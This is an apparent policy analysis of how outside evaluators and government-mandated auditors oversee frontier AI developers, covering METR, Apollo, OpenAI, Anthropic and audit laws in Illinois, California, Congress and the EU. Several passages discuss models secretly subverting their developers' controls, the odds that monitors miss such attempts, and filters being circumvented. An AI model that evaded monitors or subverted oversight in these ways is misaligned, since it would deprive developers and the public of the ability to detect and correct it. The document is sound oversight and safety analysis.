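METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

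The investigation gave the public information it could not have worked out from Anthropic's products. In its safety document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because one person's speed is different from a whole company's.

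The results may also bear on whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her reading, not a finding of the investigation, but outsiders could hardly have made the comparison without the report.

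The public still can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret the data, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

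Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it does not explain why a second group of outside experts could not see them in confidence. Readers would then not have to rely on METR's judgement alone, and competitors would not learn the details.

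### Outside staff with desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and let them publish key findings without editorial control. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the companies' negotiations who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

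The companies worried that an evaluator could take secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make evaluators less able to compare companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing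 the redacted text.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can object in public.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR's team is in this tier.

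The tiers let a new evaluator build trust, and Anthropic has promised to consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. But the tiers also put the strictest limits on the evaluators the public knows least about. If SecureBio's next review were very critical, Anthropic could legally stop it.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds model designs because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share them after an internal review if the stakes justify doing so. The team is also isolated from other METR researchers who work with Anthropic. McCandlish described the 11-week investigation as separate from the embedding scheme, so the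 heavy redactions in that investigation are not evidence of how Anthropic will use its narrower rights to redact under the new terms.

Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its regulator or end the arrangement, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

The evaluators' access under this arrangement looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since they can check much of what Anthropic tells them against its internal records. The arrangement cannot reach AAL-4 while the company decides which systems are off limits.

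### OpenAI's pilot and its four agreements

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI computers never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

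OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. This limit is stricter than the one METR accepted at Anthropic, because readers can't account for redactions they don't know about.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

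1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. Suppose models had tried to subvert OpenAI's controls five times, and monitoring had the same independent chance of catching each attempt. If that chance were 90 per cent, monitoring would miss all five only once in 100,000 cases. If it were 10 per cent, monitoring would miss all five 59 per cent of the time, and a clean record would be weak evidence of how the models had behaved.

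OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, training data, training-run records and access to unfinished versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions on similar terms, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

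Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in August and the logs show the gap, Apollo can publish it. If the logs don't show it, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that only its employees remember, and learning those facts is the main reason to interview employees.

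The other three agreements have different purposes. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and would set its own priorities within that run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it offers the public less assurance than an assessment written for outsiders.

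Critics object that the evaluators' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The article also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

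OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo agrees that the pilot is limited and, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment. The same article cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who argues that an outsider needs such access, including to the training data, to tell whether a model that does well on a test of resistance to shutdown is well behaved or was trained for the test.

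### The arrangements side by side

| Assessment | Access | Duration | Who sets the questions | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model over the internet, its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Not published | METR | OpenAI, for anything that depends on non-public information |
| METR's report on four companies | Internal models and non-public information | A window of one month | METR | Nobody, but a company could withdraw or redact its own information |
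| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Three weeks | Not published | OpenAI, for everything beyond a broad summary |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | Internal data, results of unreleased models, interviews | 11 weeks | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Nobody for the overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the evidence |
| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | Limited, for one chapter of a risk report | One review | Limited to the chapter | Anthropic |
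| METR's team embedded at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | Since October 2026 | METR | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data, code and approved staff | Four months | Four agreed claims | Nobody for an unfavourable finding as such, but OpenAI can redact evidence and decline to confirm what staff say |

METR's embedded team has the best combination of access and publication rights. Other evaluations have been stronger on one than the other. METR and Redwood saw the code of OpenAI's monitoring system but could publish only a summary, while METR could publish its report on four companies without anyone's approval but had less direct access. Developers are likely to ask for tighter control over publication as access improves, because they have more to lose when an evaluator has seen more.

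A developer can also influence a report without having the power to veto it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, states that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public details, while the researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. Such changes can matter even when the findings stay the same, because many readers take in little beyond the tone and the summary.

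METR has proposed that developers agree in advance to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and let them describe the limits on their access and any redactions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private interviews help only if employees believe they can speak safely. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said it had done so because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

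Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor agents' thinking. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three fired researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly.

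OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also promised to continue working with outside assessors, and the company announced the four agreements about five weeks later.

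There is too little public evidence to decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not described the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say nobody gave them the details. Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator could still break a rule about what to share, especially if the rule is unclear.

The effect on future audits depends more on what other employees conclude than on who is right. In the Larkfield example, an auditor who interviewed ten of 60 engineers had a 43 per cent chance of reaching someone who knew about the skipped test. If each of those who knew had a one-in-three chance of mentioning it, the auditor's chance of hearing about it would fall to 16 per cent. OpenAI's list of approved employees may help a little, since the people on it know that they may talk to Apollo, but it does not help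 an employee who is not on the list and has noticed something that the others have missed.

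## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

An auditor with good access may still be lenient if it depends on the developer for income or for being invited back. Governments can reduce that dependence by deciding who picks the auditor, who pays it and who can bar it from auditing. Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, but developers there will choose and pay their own auditors. California has written rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one.

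### What an unfavourable report costs the auditor

An auditor that cared only about money would pass a bad system if:

d × V > q × L

- V is the value to the auditor of working for the developer again.
- d is how far an unfavourable report lowers the chance of that.
- q is the chance that someone later discovers the wrong pass.
- L is what the auditor would then lose.

Suppose that future audits of Larkfield are worth $4 million to its auditor, and that an unfavourable report would cut the auditor's chance of getting them from 90 to 40 per cent. An honest unfavourable report would then cost the auditor an expected $2 million (0.5 × $4 million). If a wrong pass has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, the expected penalty is $1 million. The auditor would therefore be $1 million better off, on average, if it wrongly passed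 Larkfield.

Real auditors also care about doing the job properly, so the formula exaggerates the temptation. But it does show what a government can change. The government can lower d by taking the choice of auditor away from Larkfield, raise q by having someone repeat part of the audit, or raise L by issuing a licence that the auditor can lose. In this example, the auditor would be better off being honest if q rose above 20 per cent.

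### Five ways to choose and pay

A developer that hires and pays its auditor controls the auditor's fee and access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member, on what evaluators have told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters. Neither statement shows that an evaluator changed a finding.

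Donations can replace the audit fee. METR relies on them, and it declined payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But Saurous was describing METR's own position, so donations evidently don't remove the pressure. For a non-profit like METR, V is access to the next model instead of the next fee. Donations may be too small or irregular to pay for compulsory audits every year. A donor who owns shares in an AI company also has a conflict of interest.

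Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Larkfield then couldn't punish a strict auditor by cutting its fee, but it could still choose a different one the next year, unless the fund or the state made the choice. The Gujarat experiment combined a central fund with random assignment, so it doesn't show what a fund would achieve by itself.

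When the state assigns the auditor, an unfavourable report hardly affects the auditor's future work. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in the example, honesty costs the auditor only $200,000, well below the expected penalty of $1 million. Larkfield could still make the auditor's work difficult by delaying documents or interviews, so assignment works best when the law also gives the auditor a right to both. The officials who assign auditors need to know which ones are competent to assess which developers, and they may have only a few to choose from.

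Finally, government inspectors can audit the developer. They don't depend on the developer for business and can use legal powers to get access. But governments struggle to match developers' salaries, and an inspector may hope to work for the developer later. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign ones may also prefer not to find problems. This political pressure could be weaker or stronger than the commercial pressure on private auditors, depending on the government.

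In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged companies to give several outside evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let each group decide for itself what to publish. A developer would then gain less by excluding a group that criticized it, because the others could report the same problem.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois law SB 315 requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

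The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with a section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. If Larkfield promises a yearly filter test in its framework and runs one, it can get a clean report on that point even if the test is too easy.

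Under the Illinois law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the results, for example by offering a bonus for a clean report. The hope of winning next year's contract could still influence the auditor, because the developer can pick a new one every year without giving a reason. Illinois doesn't license auditors. They need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but the developer is the first to judge whether they have it.

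The law is stronger on access. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may forbid notes or copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, so readers will usually know that a redaction exists, unlike readers of the summary of OpenAI's monitoring review. The report must name the people who carried out the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature.

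An unfavourable report brings no penalty by itself. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that had no audit or that broke its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. A report of serious deviations could still hurt a developer more than the fine, because the attorney general could use it as evidence and customers might leave.

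### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. An executive order later that month brought the register's opening forward to 2027, but the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

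According to Mondaq, auditors register mainly by listing their services, their certifications, the laws they audit under and the procedures they follow. The register will therefore identify auditors without proving that they are competent. Its main protection is that anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

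Several of those rules concern independence. An auditor can't assess its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Its staff can't seek or accept a job with that company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law mentions no such period. Under the register, a staff member who hopes to join Larkfield next year therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

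The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). A state agency will designate auditors as IVOs if they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has qualified staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity. An IVO can still take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

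Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California, but the bill gives them one legal reason to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat the fact that an audit took place as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq reads this as a possible mitigating factor but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. The wording refers to having an audit, not passing one, so courts will have to decide how much an unfavourable audit helps a defendant.

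### The panel's proposals of 18 November

Newsom's order also asked four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to recommend changes to the state's safety laws. Their proposals would require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News. The state would set the baseline standards, so auditors would no longer check a company only against its own rules.

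CalMatters reports that the panel would license IVOs and let the state revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. But it recommended only that California "consider" having officials assign auditors to companies. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system.

Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This might give companies slightly more reason to ask for smaller audits. With a 10 per cent surcharge, for example, a $3 million audit would cost Larkfield $3.3 million. A charge based on revenue or computing power wouldn't have that effect.

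None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

### The FRONTIER Act

Under H.R. 9925, a bipartisan federal bill, an auditor would check whether a developer follows its safety framework, and an IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, values this division because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards into law.

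The bill uses spending as well as training compute to decide who is covered. The yearly audit would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also need an IVO. The IVO would assess them continuously and could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer couldn't make its audit easy by promising very little in its framework.

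The IVO tests whether the safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This test could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and has a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, so the model could pass, even if different people would benefit and suffer. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which a developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

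The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on licensing to keep IVOs strict. The bill would require an applicant to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its proposed methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored them.

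This raises L in the formula for a wrong pass, the mistake that matters most. It has less effect on q, because a model can have inadequate safeguards for years without causing a disaster that exposes them. The exception might also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by putting every conceivable warning in their reports, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

The developer would still hire its own IVO. An IVO that earned all its income from three AI companies would be hard to call independent of the industry. The bill leaves the rules on funding to the Under Secretary and requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

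An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Ordinary violations of the act could cost up to $1 million a day each, and violations of an emergency order up to $10 million. A developer that went without an audit for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

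The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including audits. Its sponsors name the Illinois act as an example of the laws they mean, and the same clause would probably block much of what the California panel proposes. The Illinois act already allows developers to comply by following a federal law that the state designates as equivalent.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no further action recorded by 9 September. Later that month Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

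### The European Code and the White House accord

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must have independent outside evaluators test their models for each major risk, in addition to their own tests. The company chooses the evaluators. It can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

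The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could make them harder to find by offering poor terms. If Larkfield offered two days of access and demanded control over publication, good evaluators might refuse, and Larkfield could report that it had found none. The EU's AI Office would need to examine the terms of the offer as well as the number of replies.

The White House has relied on a voluntary accord. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Courts cannot enforce the accord, and it provides no penalty for a company that drops its auditor, though breaking a public promise could embarrass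 the company. When Newsom released the panel's recommendations, he complained that Trump leaves the regulation of AI "up to the companies themselves".

| Rule | Developers covered | What the assessor checks | Assessor | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | An independent third party that the developer hires | No penalty for a bad report as such; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for having no audit or breaking the framework |
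| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (law) | None are required to have an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law, or the risks of a system | A registered auditor or a designated IVO, hired by the client | No set penalty for the client; the state can remove a bad auditor |
| California panel (proposal) | Developers of powerful AI systems | State baseline standards | A licensed IVO, possibly assigned by the state | State enforcement, including emergency shutdown |
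| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimums | An independent third party that the developer hires | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | Corrective action; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
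| EU Code (voluntary, but tied to the AI Act) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Each major risk of the model | Independent evaluators that the company chooses | The company must reconsider the risk; the Commission can order corrections and impose fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six technology companies | Internal controls | An external auditor | Nothing enforceable |

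### Audits done only to comply

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can also make it harder for assessors to win internal support for deeper changes. An engineer may welcome a visiting expert's help with a weak filter, but become guarded if the expert's notes could reach the attorney general.

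Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will use voluntary tests as a performance to reassure the public, and she argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both may be right, because much depends on what the law requires the auditor to determine. A company can satisfy the Illinois audit by carefully following a modest framework. Doing the minimum would be harder if the auditor had to find the remaining risk acceptable. Such a rule would need a clearer acceptance criterion than the FRONTIER Act's, or people would just argue about the auditor's judgement instead of the company's paperwork.

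Publishing more of the auditor's work could also help. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality. This raises q in the formula, since experts outside the firm are more likely to notice a lazy or lenient audit if they can read it.

### Finding enough auditors without shutting out new ones

Illinois's start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that the law requires, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Relatively few people may be needed. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two years of work for one person. If ten developers each needed an audit of that size every year, they would need 20 full-time assessors in total. Auditing whole companies would take more people, but probably hundreds rather than tens of thousands.

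The harder problem is finding people with the right mix of skills and no ties to the developers. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the fields an evaluation may need. They also propose that auditors study the incentives inside a company. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or have recently left them, and independence rules exclude some of these people.

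Business groups have argued for waiting because the field is immature. According to Citizen Portal's summary, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She argued that a register without such standards would encourage uneven audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses couldn't function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. His comparison supports having auditors eventually, but it doesn't answer her point about standards, because financial auditors can use accounting rules that took decades to develop.

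A delay would also have drawbacks, because auditors learn partly by doing audits, and few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to buy. California could reduce the risk of false confidence by making clear that registration is not a mark of quality. SB 813 already requires the state to announce that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system.

Licensing can also protect established firms. Suppose that keeping a licence costs $500,000 a year in fees, record-keeping and legal advice. A firm with ten clients spends $50,000 per client, but a newcomer with one client spends $500,000 on that client alone. Large accountancy firms have a further advantage in California, where AB 1405 exempts qualified accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules because their licensing board already oversees them.

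The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for all of it. A small group that knows only about pathogens could contribute without a full licence. But it would depend on a larger firm for its business, and that firm might not want a subcontractor who upsets clients. A cheaper licence limited to one type of risk would give the group more independence.

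### Harms that a catastrophic-risk audit leaves out

The California panel considered only catastrophic risk. CalMatters points out that the panel's report doesn't cover automated discrimination, job losses or threats to children's mental health. An auditor following its proposals could give Larkfield a good review even if the agent were rejecting job applicants because of their race.

The report argues that a system of accredited auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to assess other harms later. Parts of that system, such as the rules on access, payment and conflicts of interest, would carry over, but the auditors' skills mostly wouldn't. Someone who can tell whether a model helps to build a virus may know nothing about employment law. The narrow scope is defensible as a first step if the certificate states it clearly, so that an employer who buys the agent doesn't assume the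 auditor checked for discrimination.

### Competing standards and an audit standards board

A developer that can't buy a clean report may still be able to choose an IVO with an easier standard. Suppose one IVO requires filters to stop 98 per cent of harmful requests and another requires 95 per cent. Larkfield, whose filter stops 96 per cent, hires the second. Neither IVO has acted dishonestly, but the first loses business and may eventually lower its requirement. Credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure before 2008.

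Both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act leave room for this because they ask applicants to propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the government then has to reject the weak ones. An earlier version of SB 813 included a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has neither. It requires working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

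Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that producing more audit standards can do harm, because the standards contradict one another and go out of date. They propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods and update them as AI changes. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting, where institutions maintain the standards instead of publishing them once. With such a board, Larkfield could still choose its auditor, but it could not choose whether the requirement was 95 or 98 per cent.

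If a single board overlooked a weakness, such as a way to get around filters, every auditor in the country might overlook it too, whereas competing IVOs would at least try different tests. The board could reduce this risk by setting minimum tests and requiring each auditor to add some of its own. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and each IVO would propose its methods. A single board would also give developers only one body to lobby. But the Under Secretary is a political appointee with many other duties, and a board whose members served fixed terms might find it easier to tighten a standard over industry objections.

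## How often risks and safeguards are reviewed

An audit finding describes a system as it was when tested. Larkfield may change its agent the following week, and criminals may find a way around the filter even if Larkfield changes nothing. A standard therefore has to state when a developer must repeat an assessment, which parts to repeat, and what the developer may sell in the meantime.

### Dates, events and indicators

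A review can start on a fixed date, after an event, or when a monitored number crosses a limit.

Reviews on fixed dates take place even if nobody has noticed a problem, and managers can't skip them by arguing that a change was too small to matter. But if reviews are six months apart and a fault begins at a random time, the next review is three months away on average.

Events that typically trigger a review are a new model, a new tool, the first use of a model by the developer's own staff, and a serious incident. Event triggers prompt a review sooner than fixed dates do, but they miss gradual change. If ten updates each raise an agent's success rate by 5 per cent, and each is too small to count as an event, the rate rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰) without triggering a review. Event triggers also depend on someone recognising the event and reporting it.

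To use an indicator, Larkfield could send 50 planted break-in requests through its product every week and start a review if its safeguards stopped fewer than 45. This would reveal a broken filter within days, but it wouldn't reveal tricks that criminals invent after the requests are written. Even if the safeguards stop 95 per cent of such requests on average, chance would trigger about two unnecessary reviews a year.

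Scheduled reports alone are not enough to catch failures in a developer's safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in bioweapon filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company also downgraded the verdict it had published on the subject in a regular report in February. Measuring the share of conversations that passed through the filters each day might have exposed the gap almost immediately.

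Brundage and colleagues propose choosing the review method according to how fast the thing under review changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor the product's behaviour and settings. The European Commission's Code of Practice also combines methods, with companies running lighter tests between full assessments at points they choose in advance. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access.

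Caputo and colleagues want developers to assign a risk tier before the main training run, based on predicted capabilities, and to repeat the classification at set points until after release. The early classification lets a developer prepare the safeguards while it trains the model.

### When an old finding lapses

Without further rules, an audit report on a company's website looks equally valid however old it is. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If a condition stopped being met, the certificate would be automatically flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change.

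Larkfield's claim that its safeguards stop nine in ten workable attempts might depend on four conditions: customers use the version that the auditor tested, every request passes through the filter, the monitoring team is on duty all week, and no working jailbreak is public. If a working jailbreak becomes public, the claim lapses the same day. Larkfield then no longer has good grounds for the nine-in-ten figure, though this doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous.

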